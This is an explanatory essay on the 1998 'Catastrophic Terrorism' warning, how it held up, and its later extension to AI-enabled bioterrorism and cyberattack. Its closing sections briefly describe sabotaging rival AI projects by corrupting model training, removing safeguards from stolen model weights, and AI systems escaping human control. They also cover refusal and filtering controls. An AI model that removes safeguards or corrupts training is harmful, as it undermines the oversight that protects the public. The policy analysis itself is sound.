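# Catastrophic terrorism: the 1998 warning and the argument that AI could enable mass-casualty attacks

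## What did Carter, Deutch and Zelikow mean by catastrophic terrorism?

Catastrophic terrorism is a term in American security policy for an attack outside traditional warfare that does harm on the scale of a war. Ashton Carter, John Deutch and Philip Zelikow described the idea in *Catastrophic Terrorism* (1998), an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that non-state actors (groups or individuals who are not part of a government) might soon acquire weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and that the United States had not organized itself to stop them. WMD usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but Carter, Deutch and Zelikow also included computer viruses. Some people now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, warning that AI systems could give small groups the skills for a biological attack or a cyberattack.

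### The authors and their study group

All three had worked in the government they were criticizing. Carter, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, had been an assistant secretary of defense and later became secretary. Deutch, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been Director of Central Intelligence and deputy secretary of defense. Zelikow, a historian at the University of Virginia, had served on the staff of the National Security Council and has since written about AI.

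The article condenses Carter, Deutch and Zelikow's longer report, *Catastrophic Terrorism: Elements of a National Policy*, which Stanford University published in October 1998. Both came out of the Catastrophic Terrorism Study Group, a nine-month collaboration of faculty from Harvard, MIT, Stanford and the University of Virginia. Carter and Deutch chaired the group, and Zelikow directed it. Its members included William Perry, a former secretary of defense; Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA; and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long worked against biological weapons.

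The group first met in Washington on November 25, 1997, under the name "Universities Study Group on Grand Terrorism". It decided there to recommend responses rather than analyze the threat further, as Carter, Deutch and Zelikow told the members in *First Meeting on Nov. 25; Plans for Next Meetings* (1997). Yet when Zelikow (1998) circulated some recent articles on the subject in *Plan for Meeting on January 28*, he remarked that even the better outside work was sketchy and tentative. In keeping with the group's decision, most of the published article concerns offices, committees and budgets. It makes the case that an attack might come in a few paragraphs and does not estimate a probability.

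They could point to recent attacks. On February 26, 1993, a bomb in the parking garage under the World Trade Center in New York killed six people and hurt more than a thousand, according to the FBI's *First Strike* (2008). In March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, and in April a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Parachini (2016), in *The World Trade Center Bombers (1993)*, groups these three attacks together because the people behind them wanted to kill as many people as possible. On August 7, 1998, when the group had almost finished its work, truck bombs at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed 224 people, including 12 Americans, according to the CIA's *US Embassy Bombings in East Africa*. President Clinton responded with airstrikes in Sudan and Afghanistan.

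None of these attacks came near the scale that worried the study group. Carter and colleagues expected a successful WMD attack to kill thousands or tens of thousands of people. They asked readers to imagine that the 1993 bomb had been nuclear or had effectively spread a deadly pathogen.

### Consequences or weapons

The article does not define the term in a single sentence. Carter did so in *National Innovation to Combat Catastrophic Terrorism* (2001), a book chapter that originated in a talk he gave on April 30, 1999, according to the agenda in Layne (2001), *Automation in Threat Reduction and Infectious Disease Research*. He defined catastrophic terrorism as an attack "outside the context of traditional warfare but with war-scale consequences". A biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack could qualify, depending on the size of the harm. His examples were the destruction of Oklahoma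 City, rather than one building in it, and the total destruction of both World Trade Center towers and the area around them. He ranked hostage takings, marketplace bombings and airplane hijackings orders of magnitude lower.

The study group initially defined its subject by the type of weapon. In his January 1998 memo, Zelikow defined "grand terrorism" as politically motivated violence against civilians or off-duty soldiers by private groups or clandestine state agents who use, or contemplate using, weapons of mass destruction. He took his list of weapons from federal law and added software that could damage vital computer code badly enough to threaten public services. The article mostly keeps to this approach, but it also refers to consequences when it describes a watershed event that would rank with Pearl Harbor.

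The choice matters because a nerve-gas attack that kills a handful of people meets only the weapon-based definition, while an attack that kills thousands by ordinary means meets only Carter's. Carter's wording is better for judging whether the warning came true, since the three men feared harm on the scale of war. A list of weapons can be more useful to an intelligence agency, because it can search for a weapon before an attack, whereas the consequences are visible only afterward.

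Carter and colleagues wrote that the danger of WMD use against America and its allies was greater than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that catastrophic terrorism could happen the next month. Carter sounded less alarmed before a Senate subcommittee in March 2000. In *The Perils of Complacency* (2000), he put catastrophic terrorism on an "A-list" of five dangers that might come to threaten American survival or the American way of life. The list also included a Russian collapse into chaos and aggression, and he described the dangers on it as neither imminent nor certain. In December 1999, a federal advisory panel on the country's readiness for WMD terrorism agreed that a devastating attack was possible, but complained that some people had begun to depict it as probable.

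Carter's side could partly answer that their case never depended on high odds of harm to any one citizen. At a Harvard panel in May 1999, which Sofen reported in *Catastrophic Terrorism Forewarned*, Carter's colleague Richard Falkenrath told the audience they did not need to go home and buy gas masks. He called the issue one of national security policy, not public safety. That explains why a government should plan for an unlikely attack, but deciding how much to spend requires some idea of the odds.

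### The argument

Carter and colleagues' first premise was that terrorists now acted for a wider range of reasons than before. Their examples were Aum Shinrikyo and the Unabomber, a lone American who sent bombs through the mail. They also argued that because nobody could beat the United States on a conventional battlefield, its enemies would look for unconventional means. Carter later reasoned that groups with messianic or vengeful aims were more likely to attempt mass killing because they have nothing to lose, while a group that hopes to become a legitimate political force has a good deal to lose from it. This fits poorly with Zelikow's working definition, which required a political motive.

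Carter, Deutch and Zelikow wrote that new technology had made biological weapons at least as deadly as chemical or nuclear ones, and that technology in general was easier to get. Russia held tens of thousands of weapons and the material for tens of thousands more, and looked as if it might be sliding into turmoil. Drug traffickers, arms dealers and money launderers had also built international networks that terrorists could use. Buying or stealing a Russian warhead takes money and contacts, whereas making a pathogen takes scientific skill. The article contains almost nothing on how hard that skill is to acquire.

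Modern societies had also come to depend on what Carter, Deutch and Zelikow called a "nearly invisible and fragile network" for distributing energy and information, so the same attack could do more damage than before.

Carter, Deutch and Zelikow's strongest claim was about the American government's separation of law enforcement from national security. Intelligence agencies look for threats abroad before anything has happened. The police and the FBI mostly respond to information about crimes, work toward a trial under rules of evidence, and must respect citizens' rights. A terrorist group can include both Americans and foreigners and can move people and materials in and out of the country, as the 1993 bombers had shown. The three feared that each side of the government would assume the other was responsible for such a group, and that neither would deal with it.

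In his 2001 chapter, Carter extended the point about access into a trend, writing that destructive power was falling into the hands of "smaller and smaller groups of people". He called this an inevitable consequence of time and advancing technology, which is a much bigger claim than any in the 1998 article. A trend driven by technology itself would outlast those dangers that were specific to 1998, above all the state of Russia, and anyone can apply it to whatever technology comes next. Carter offered no measurements of the trend, and he did not separate the power of a tool from a small group's ability to make it work.

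Two details of the 1998 article bear on that gap. The first is that it included cyberattacks. Carter, Deutch and Zelikow named computer viruses in their opening list of weapons, and they observed that a cyberweapon can be deployed entirely electronically, with nothing for a satellite or a border guard to find.

The other is a concession in the passage on intelligence. State-backed groups, Carter and colleagues wrote, tend to be either large and leaky or small and feckless. A group without a state may be "small, feckless, and pathological, too." They meant this as encouragement, because clumsy plotters make mistakes and good intelligence can catch them. But it also counts against the second premise, a point they did not pursue. If the people most willing to kill on this scale are also bad at organizing themselves, easier access to technology may not lead many of them to use it.

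### The remedies

Their proposals follow mainly from their diagnosis of a divided government. The best known is a National Terrorism Intelligence Center, which would collect and analyze information from both sides of the divide and warn of attacks. Their example was Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had used sarin on civilians nearly a year before the subway attack. Japanese newspapers had reported it, yet the American government knew nothing, and Japanese agencies did not know what other organizations in Japan had found out. They wanted the center in the FBI rather than the CIA because it would have access to domestic police data. The Director of Central Intelligence would chair its operating committee, and its director would come alternately from the two agencies. To protect civil liberties, the center would have no power to arrest or prosecute and would be subject to existing oversight by courts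 and Congress.

A second proposal would make developing prohibited weapons a crime for which any country could try an individual, as countries already can with pirates and hijackers. The idea came from Meselson, who later explained the reasoning with Robinson in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2003). The existing treaties on these weapons mainly bind states. If a scientist helps make a biological weapon at home, his government does nothing, and he then travels abroad, the country he visits generally has no law under which to charge him. Under the draft convention, any member state that found him on its territory would have to prosecute or extradite him, whatever his nationality and wherever he had done the work. The convention would cover only people who acted knowingly, and following a superior's orders would not be a defense.

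This might well frighten a supplier, an official or a hired expert. It seems less likely to frighten groups that, by Carter's account, have nothing to lose. Zelikow had raised the same doubt about deterrence in general, which has to work on the "particular, strange rationality" of whoever it is meant to deter. The convention is also still a draft. The Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* records that no international law yet makes individuals criminally liable for what the biological and chemical weapons treaties prohibit.

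To counter cyberattacks, Carter and colleagues proposed a National Information Assurance Institute, a nonprofit laboratory that companies and universities would run with some government staff and contracts. Private companies owned the systems at risk, but they were wary of working with the government because of the cost, the unclear risk and possible heavy-handed intervention. They also had good reason to hide their vulnerabilities from competitors and little incentive to pay for research that everyone would share. As a neutral body, the institute could assess companies in confidence, train their staff and publish standards. Insurers might then enforce those standards through their ratings, without new regulation.

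The plan for emergencies gave the military a larger role. Carter, Deutch and Zelikow thought the FBI could manage an ordinary attack, but that if a large WMD attack were imminent, the White House would bypass the usual arrangements and turn to the Defense Department, which alone had the people and equipment. They preferred to plan for that openly. Two Catastrophic Terrorism Response Offices would prepare in advance and take charge only when the president and the defense secretary activated them. A small, secret office in the Pentagon would plan strikes to prevent an attack or retaliate for it. The other, at the military command responsible for defending American territory, would work with the National Guard and civilian agencies to contain an attack and care for its victims.

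The group knew that using soldiers inside the United States raised a legal problem. Zelikow circulated a memo with *Plan for Meeting on February 16* (1998) about the statute that makes it a crime to use the Army or Air Force for law enforcement without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress had already made exceptions for emergencies involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The memo suggested that a wider military role in dealing with attacks on computer networks and other infrastructure would need new legislation.

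Nearly two dozen agencies were separately buying vaccines, detectors and protective gear, and Congress had no overall plan against which to judge their purchases. Carter, Deutch and Zelikow wanted a single acquisition council chaired by a Pentagon official, because the Defense Department had the best record in government of developing technology and buying it quickly in bulk. They admitted that civilian agencies might resent this, but argued that manufacturers would design for the Pentagon's orders anyway and that a seat on the council would give the other agencies a say.

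### The fear of the day after

A recurring concern is the harm Americans might do to themselves in responding to an attack. Carter and colleagues warned that the United States might adopt "draconian measures", including wider surveillance of citizens, detention of suspects and freer use of deadly force. Carter went further and wrote that people should fear an ill-conceived and panicky response as much as the attack. He therefore wanted to settle the rules early, while people could still argue about them calmly.

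Carter, Deutch and Zelikow wanted the government to have authority to monitor any group that might have the motive and the means to use such weapons. As a long-term aim, they wanted it to identify every person and all freight entering the country. Their safeguards on these powers lay mostly in the design of the institutions. Carter later proposed a more direct safeguard in *Roles for the White House and the New Department* (2002), testimony he gave nine months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Britain's long struggle with Irish terrorism suggested to him that governments seldom give back emergency powers once the threat recedes. He therefore asked that every such power carry a sunset clause, so that it would lapse unless the government could produce credible and specific evidence of an imminent attack.

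## How well has the 1998 warning held up?

Carter, Deutch and Zelikow were right about the scale of the terrorism to come but have so far been wrong about the weapons. Less than three years after their article appeared, terrorists used knives and hijacked airliners to kill almost 3,000 people in one morning. No non-state group has ever killed 1,000 people in an attack with a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, and no cyberattack by such a group has come close to that toll.

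### Critics in the 1990s

The Israeli political scientist Ehud Sprinzak had already criticized the idea in print when the article came out. *The Great Superterrorism Scare* (1998) identified two assumptions behind Washington's alarm. The first was that anybody with a college science education could make enough of a chemical or biological agent in a basement to devastate a city. The second was that the world was full of fanatics eager to try. Sprinzak accepted most of the first, at least for the few terrorists who could handle an agent safely and spread it efficiently, but called the second "utterly false". He argued that most terrorists want public sympathy and hope to live to benefit from it, and that they become violent slowly, in groups, and in plain view. He did worry about apocalyptic cults, groups seeking revenge for a genocide, and small alienated cells, which would probably lack the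 skill. He left out Hamas and Hizballah because they wanted to survive politically.

In February 1999 an essay in The New York Review of Books criticized the article by name and compared its scenario to Chicken Little's falling sky. The essay objected that nobody could measure the real odds and that the article gave no cost estimates for a program that would take money from health, education and pensions. It also warned that the program would justify American attacks anywhere in the world to prevent a danger that Washington merely sensed.

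Carter and colleagues partly addressed the question of the odds by proposing a nonprofit center for strategic risk analysis, under contract to the FBI, because they thought government agencies did this work badly. But they recommended new offices and powers before anyone had done the analysis. Their better defense was that a country does itself less damage by preparing calmly than by improvising in a panic. Sprinzak did not really dispute that. He wrote that "the debate boils down to money," and he too wanted better intelligence on radical groups and wanted the FBI to be able to act before it could prove criminal intent.

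In *Terrorists and biological weapons*, the historian of science Susan Wright (2006) reconstructs how US funding to counter bioterrorism grew. She describes President Clinton as frightened by a thriller, *The Cobra Event*, in which a scientist infects New York with an engineered virus. In March 1998 the White House held an exercise about a similar virus for some forty senior officials, and nobody there discussed whether terrorists could make one. In April Clinton met seven experts, chosen largely by people already convinced of the danger. The health department's budget for countering bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal 1998 to $173.1 million a year later. The *Foreign Affairs* article came late in this sequence and lent authority to a policy already under way, though Carter and Deutch had also sat on a Pentagon panel that in 1997 recommended an extra $1 billion for chemical and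 biological defense.

According to Wright, six of the seven experts later benefited from the biodefense industry as members of biotechnology companies or advisers to them. That may help explain why the alarm spread so fast, but it doesn't prove the experts wrong. Her evidence of dissent inside the government matters more. Congress's auditors complained repeatedly that nobody had done a sound assessment of the threat. Paul Pillar, deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism center, objected that the term "weapons of mass destruction" confused the type of weapon with the number of deaths, since earlier chemical and biological attacks had killed few people.

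### Small death tolls

The record up to 2001 supports Pillar. One study that Wright cites examined 269 alleged uses of biological agents around the world in the twentieth century. Only 27 were substantiated cases involving a terrorist organization, and in most of those the group had merely threatened to use an agent, tried to get one or shown interest. Five involved use or attempted use. In the only one known to have hurt anybody, the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, and nobody died.

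Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest evidence that money and scientists are not enough to make a working biological weapon. Senate investigators reported that the cult had some 50,000 members, more than $1 billion in assets and a team of university-trained scientists. By Sprinzak's count, it attempted six biological attacks between 1990 and 1994, and all of them failed. It then turned to sarin, which killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 in the Tokyo subway the following March. (Accounts from the 1990s give 12 for Tokyo.) The police interfered little with the cult throughout, although a Japanese magazine had been reporting on its violence since 1989. Some officials in Washington took the subway attack as proof that terrorists had crossed a threshold. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, drew the opposite lesson, because a group with nearly unlimited funds had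 failed to make a working biological weapon.

*Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, by the analyst Peter Bergen (CTC Sentinel, a West Point journal, 2026), reviews what has happened since the warning. In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories, who died in 2008 before standing trial. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack of the period was carried out by someone inside the American defense effort, who did not have to overcome the obstacles that had stopped Aum.

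The letters fit the sceptics' predictions better than anyone else's. Sprinzak had thought the real danger was widespread panic after a small incident that killed a few dozen people. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman had told a conference in April 1999 that even a deliberately small attack could have enormous psychological effects.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs between late 2006 and mid-2007. The CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. The Islamic State, which grew out of that group, had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine bombs dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. Plotters in Britain, Germany and India tried to make ricin but never used it. By contrast,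 in 2016 a man with semi-automatic weapons and no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters had killed. Bergen concludes that the barriers to chemical and biological weapons were very high, though he thinks AI may now lower them.

A defender of the 1998 article can reply that governments helped keep the barriers to such attacks high. The article's most specific fear was of loose Russian weapons. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reports that an American program begun in 1991 had by then helped destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads and clear Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan of theirs. Richard Lugar was one of the two senators who created the program, so he was not a neutral judge of it. But if the program did prevent a theft, the record would not show it. This defense is weaker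 for homemade weapons, because Aum and the Islamic State had the time and space to work on theirs and still did poorly.

### September 11

September 11 met Carter's definition of catastrophic terrorism and closely matched one of his examples. In a forum printed a few months later in Harvard Magazine's *Understanding Terrorism* (2002), the moderator used Carter's term for the attack as a matter of course. The Daily Dot later called his 1998 report "farsighted". But the attack began with hijackings, which Carter had ranked far lower.

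Sprinzak defined "superterrorism" by the weapon used, so he did not count the September 11 attacks, which used conventional means. An article in The American Prospect, written soon after the attacks, criticized him for this. It argued that suicidal hijackers had turned airliners into weapons of mass destruction, with an effect reportedly like that of a small nuclear bomb. But this stretches "weapons of mass destruction" to cover anything that kills a great many people, and under that definition no forecast of a mass-casualty attack could be wrong about the weapons.

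The 1998 article's premise about motives has held up better than its premise about capabilities, though Sprinzak had rejected the first and mostly accepted the second. Al-Qaeda had political aims and killed as many people as it could, which Sprinzak had thought such groups would not do. Hamas, which he had left off his list, killed about 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, again with conventional weapons.

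The premise about a divided government also held up well. The official commission on the attacks found that the CIA learned in early 2000 that one of the future hijackers had a US visa, but did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI. Bergen describes a second failure, which no reorganization would have fixed. Senior officials received a stream of CIA warnings in the spring and summer of 2001, but they were preoccupied with hostile states and did not believe that a group like al-Qaeda was a serious threat.

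September 11 does not support the premise that advancing technology was putting mass killing within reach of small groups. In *The Architecture of Government in the Face of Terrorism* (2001), Carter blamed the surprise on America and its allies, which had spent a decade attending to Bosnia, Somalia and Haiti and had failed to invest in preventing the dangers on his "A-list". But within counterterrorism, exotic weapons had not been neglected. Pillar recalled that emergency exercises before 2001 always featured a chemical or biological attack, "never a conventional kind of thing".

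### Forecasts with dates

The 1998 article gave no probability, so events could hardly prove it wrong. More specific forecasts came from a poll of 85 specialists, including Carter, that Lugar conducted in late 2004 and early 2005. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 16.4% over five years and 29.2% over ten. Their average estimate for a radiological attack, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, was 40% over ten years. Lugar put the combined risk of any WMD attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten.

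Near the end of the first five years, Arms Control Wonk (2009) said that 2010 would have to be a very gruesome year for the estimates to hold up. Neither 2010 nor the next five years were that gruesome. The sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 came closest, killing more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. The United States and its allies attributed it to the Syrian state.

The event did not happen, but that alone does not show that the 29% forecast was wrong. The same survey's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons is a better test. On average, the specialists expected four more countries to get nuclear weapons within ten years, and 60 of the 77 who replied said between two and five. At most one country, North Korea, did, so the specialists seem to have been too pessimistic in general.

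The best-known forecast came in December 2008 from a commission that Congress had set up, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. It judged that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010) restates the reasons: terrorists were seeking such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, al-Qaeda had the reach and organization to use them, and the opportunities were "growing exponentially". The commission added that al-Qaeda would be able to make biological weapons if it recruited skilled bioscientists, but recruiting such scientists had not been enough for Aum.

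Critics objected at once. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat High or Highly Exaggerated* (2009) describes a panel about the report at which one speaker complained that the commission had offered no analysis for its forecast. Another speaker, the political scientist John Mueller, called the chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon "almost vanishingly small" because each step toward one was so difficult and expensive. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said the forecast rested on a government estimate under which a single letter bomb that killed one or several people would count.

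On that reading, the forecast may have come true. In April 2013 a Mississippi man mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and two other people, none of whom was harmed. But the WMD Commission had gone further in January 2010, predicting that "within a very few years" an attack would fundamentally change the character of life in the world's democracies. That has not happened. The condition about decisive action does not explain the failure, because the commission complained that the risk was still growing and gave the government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack.

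### What 28 years without an attack can show

Since 1998, no non-state group has killed at least 1,000 people with a weapon of mass destruction. If the chance of such an attack was the same each year, *p*, and each year was independent of the others, the chance of getting through 28 years without one was (1 − *p*)^28. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/28), or about 10%. If the yearly risk had been any higher, 28 years without an attack would have had less than a 5% chance, so the record rules out a higher risk at the 95% level.

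| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 28 years with no such attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 75% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 13% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.2% |

The Graham-Talent commission forecast a better-than-even chance of an attack over five years, which works out to about 13% a year or more. If the commission meant attacks that kill thousands, the record is strong evidence against its forecast. The specialists' estimate of a 29% chance of a nuclear attack over ten years comes to only about 3% a year, which is quite compatible with the record.

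The 10% is an upper limit, and the true figure could be very close to zero. Starting the count in 1945 lowers the limit to under 4%, but this assumes that the risk was the same in 1950 as it is now. This assumption of constant risk is the calculation's main weakness. Carter argued that the risk rises as technology spreads, and a risk that was negligible for 27 years and then jumped would leave the same record. The failed attempts are more informative than the count of zero, because researchers can study why each one failed and whether the same thing would go wrong again.

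If the risk of such an attack were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 28 years would be about one in four. A government could reasonably spend money to reduce that risk, so the absence of such an attack since 1998 doesn't show that the whole subject was a distraction, though it does count against claims that one was imminent.

### What the government built

After September 11, the United States adopted much of what the article had proposed. In 2002 the Pentagon set up Northern Command to defend American territory, and Congress voted to merge 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress wrote into law that December. The center had been a recommendation of the September 11 commission, whose staff director, Philip Zelikow, had co-written the 1998 article.

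The National Counterterrorism Center resembles the one proposed in the 1998 article. Its analysts come from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, use both foreign and domestic information, and cannot arrest anyone. Unlike the proposed center, it is not part of the FBI and reports to a new Director of National Intelligence. Even with the center in place, a man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb on Christmas Day 2009. The bomb failed to go off properly, and the WMD Commission blamed both the intelligence agencies and Congress. More than 80 committees and subcommittees shared the oversight and funding of the Department of Homeland Security, so Congress had some of the same fragmentation that "Catastrophic Terrorism" had criticized in the executive branch.

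Biodefense received billions of dollars, much of it for new drugs and vaccines. The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, a natural outbreak, tested the system. Despite months of warning, infections peaked before most Americans could get the vaccine. The new research also created a risk by bringing more people into contact with dangerous pathogens. The FBI's conclusion about the anthrax letters suggests that one such person can carry out an attack alone.

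### What the fear cost

The first harm came before September 11. In August 1998, Clinton's airstrikes destroyed a factory in Sudan that his administration believed was making chemical weapons. The 1998 article mentions the strike without criticism. In *The Terrorist Threat* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), Melvin Goodman called it an overreaction. He wrote that the plant made pharmaceuticals and had no link to terrorism, and that the CIA had analyzed its soil sample incorrectly. Some former officials still defend the decision to strike.

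The warnings may also have drawn terrorists' attention to chemical and biological weapons. Wright quotes an April 1999 letter from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, which a reporter found on a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

The Iraq war did far more harm. Bergen traces the Bush administration's preoccupation with WMD partly to the anthrax letters, which seemed to show that terrorists were already using such weapons in America, and partly to the discovery that bin Laden had met a dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist. The administration argued that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda, but he had none. The 2003 invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

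Nobody has shown that the 1998 article caused the Iraq war, which had other motives as well, but the article did contain a version of the reasoning behind it. Carter and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to shift over time, so that states would have to show that they were not secretly developing such weapons. If a state failed to do so, they thought worried nations should be entitled to take "all necessary actions for their self-defense". Washington put Iraq in a similar position in 2002, and Iraq could not prove that it had no such weapons. The essay in The New York Review of Books had warned of this danger four years earlier.

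The occupation also drove some of Saddam's former officials into an alliance with al-Qaeda. The group that emerged from it, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off the chlorine bombs, so the war helped create the link between Iraq, al-Qaeda and chemical weapons that the Bush administration had invaded to prevent.

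## How did the argument come to be made about AI?

The best-known version of the argument about AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power and water systems. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their reasoning resembles that of Carter, Deutch and Zelikow's 1998 *Foreign Affairs* article, but that article is not among their 52 references.

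Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do cite a report that Zelikow and Schmidt had written three months earlier with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. The report, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), sets out a national security agenda for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite it on a narrow point, that people may discover abilities in a published model that testers missed before its release. The report does not cite the 1998 article either.

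Two people therefore connect the 1998 article to the 2025 paper. Zelikow worked on the article and the report, and Schmidt worked on the report and the paper. This doesn't show that Schmidt got the idea from Zelikow, because several other writers had published similar reasoning in the meantime, and anyone working on AI could have read it or thought of it independently.

### The years between

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the claim most important to the AI argument. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals, who would need knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought biology deserved special attention. Danzig (2003), in *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, argued that a group able to make a biological weapon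 could "reload" and strike city after city. The September 11 attack was harder to repeat, because it had used up trained pilots and the advantage of surprise. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that deadlier weapons had always cost more, up to the atomic bomb, whose makers employed 130,000 people at the project's peak. Myhrvold (2013), in *Strategic Terrorism*, claimed that biotechnology had since made mass killing cheap. He thought the likely result was an attack "in the next decade or so" that would kill between 100,000 and a million Americans. More than 13 years later, no such attack has happened.

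The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general hypothesis in a paper circulated in 2018 and published in 2019. Bostrom (2018) proposed that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it has first built much stronger policing and global governance. One civilizational vulnerability he described is "easy nukes", a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few people willing to destroy civilization, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would be enough. Bostrom did not claim that the world is already in this position. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming more destructive, but that he had yet to see anyone produce data showing it. His objection also applies to Carter's trend of "smaller and smaller groups" and to Myhrvold's falling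 costs, since both men described what a small group might do without measuring what such groups had done.

### Zelikow's return to the subject

In their Hoover Institution report, Zelikow and colleagues wanted the United States and its allies to be ready in case "the worst people in the world" turned advanced AI against them. They meant hostile governments at least as much as terrorists. Zelikow named China among the most dangerous adversaries in a later interview with Jonathan Movroydis for Hoover. The report mentions non-state groups only a few times, so it is less of a sequel to the 1998 article than Zelikow's name on both might suggest.

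The report covers commercial AI products and models that an enemy might build for itself, but not the military's own use of AI. Zelikow thought commercial products became a national security matter once they might help somebody kill thousands of people. An enemy might build its model with military or other secret data that no company has. British and American government institutes had already begun to test companies' models before release, but those tests would not reveal what an enemy could do with a model designed to cause harm.

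Zelikow and colleagues therefore wanted governments to build such models themselves, study the worst the models could do, and develop defenses. Companies had no commercial reason to do this work and lacked the classified intelligence to do it well. But governments lacked the computing power and staff, so the two would have to work together. The report compares the task to vaccine research, in which scientists must handle dangerous pathogens and sometimes create them.

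Zelikow and colleagues wanted the government to regulate the security of the AI work as it does for the most dangerous biological research. That comparison also suggests a risk from insiders, since the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a government scientist with access to secure laboratories.

The report avoids one weakness of the 1998 article, because this time Zelikow mainly recommended analyzing the threat. He told Movroydis that predictions about what a major new technology will do are usually wrong, and that his group did not know which experts were right about AI systems escaping human control. He wanted the government to find out how serious the dangers were so that it could respond in time if necessary. The group did not ask for a ban on research, which he thought would probably be futile.

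### Why deterrence is not enough

Hendrycks and colleagues were more confident about the danger and put more emphasis on terrorists. They argued that an AI system could guide people with little training through work that now requires specialists, so small groups could carry out attacks that only states can manage today. Their example was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They added that a pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released, and that a cyberattack may be hard to trace, so a victim could blame the wrong country and start a war between great powers.

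They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a terrorist group they describe as having "limited expertise", and reason that a similar group with AI could do far more damage. But Aum had university-trained scientists and plenty of money, and its biological attacks still failed. The example supports their argument only if the cult lacked knowledge that an AI system can put into words. If its scientists lacked practical skill or worked badly together, advice from AI might have helped them much less.

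To restrain powerful states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a kind of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build a very powerful AI system, it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might spy on it, secretly corrupt the model's training, openly attack the data center's power supply, or in an extreme case bomb the building. Large data centers are hard to protect from all this, so a state that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the major powers are already in this situation.

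They do not expect this to work on "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, because such actors are "less predictable". More simply, a terrorist group that uses someone else's model has no data center to sabotage and may have no territory to attack. Myhrvold had made this point about retaliation using Timothy McVeigh, the American who bombed the federal building in Oklahoma City. He argued that if McVeigh had struck a foreign country instead, Americans would not have accepted an attack on his hometown in return.

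Pariah states fit the argument less well because they have territory and leaders who want to stay in power. Myhrvold thought the United States was well equipped to manage hostile states, even nuclear-armed ones. The stronger worry may be that these states would pass weapons or know-how to a group that nobody can deter.

If threats cannot change what rogue actors want, governments have to limit what they are able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control:

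- **Compute security** means knowing where the most powerful AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need licenses, inspectors would visit data centers, and chips could report their location and shut down in the wrong country.
- **Information security** means protecting research secrets and a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine what it can do. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.
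- **AI security** means preventing misuse of the models that companies offer to the public. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and check who their customers are. A virologist with a legitimate need could then get help that an anonymous user could not.

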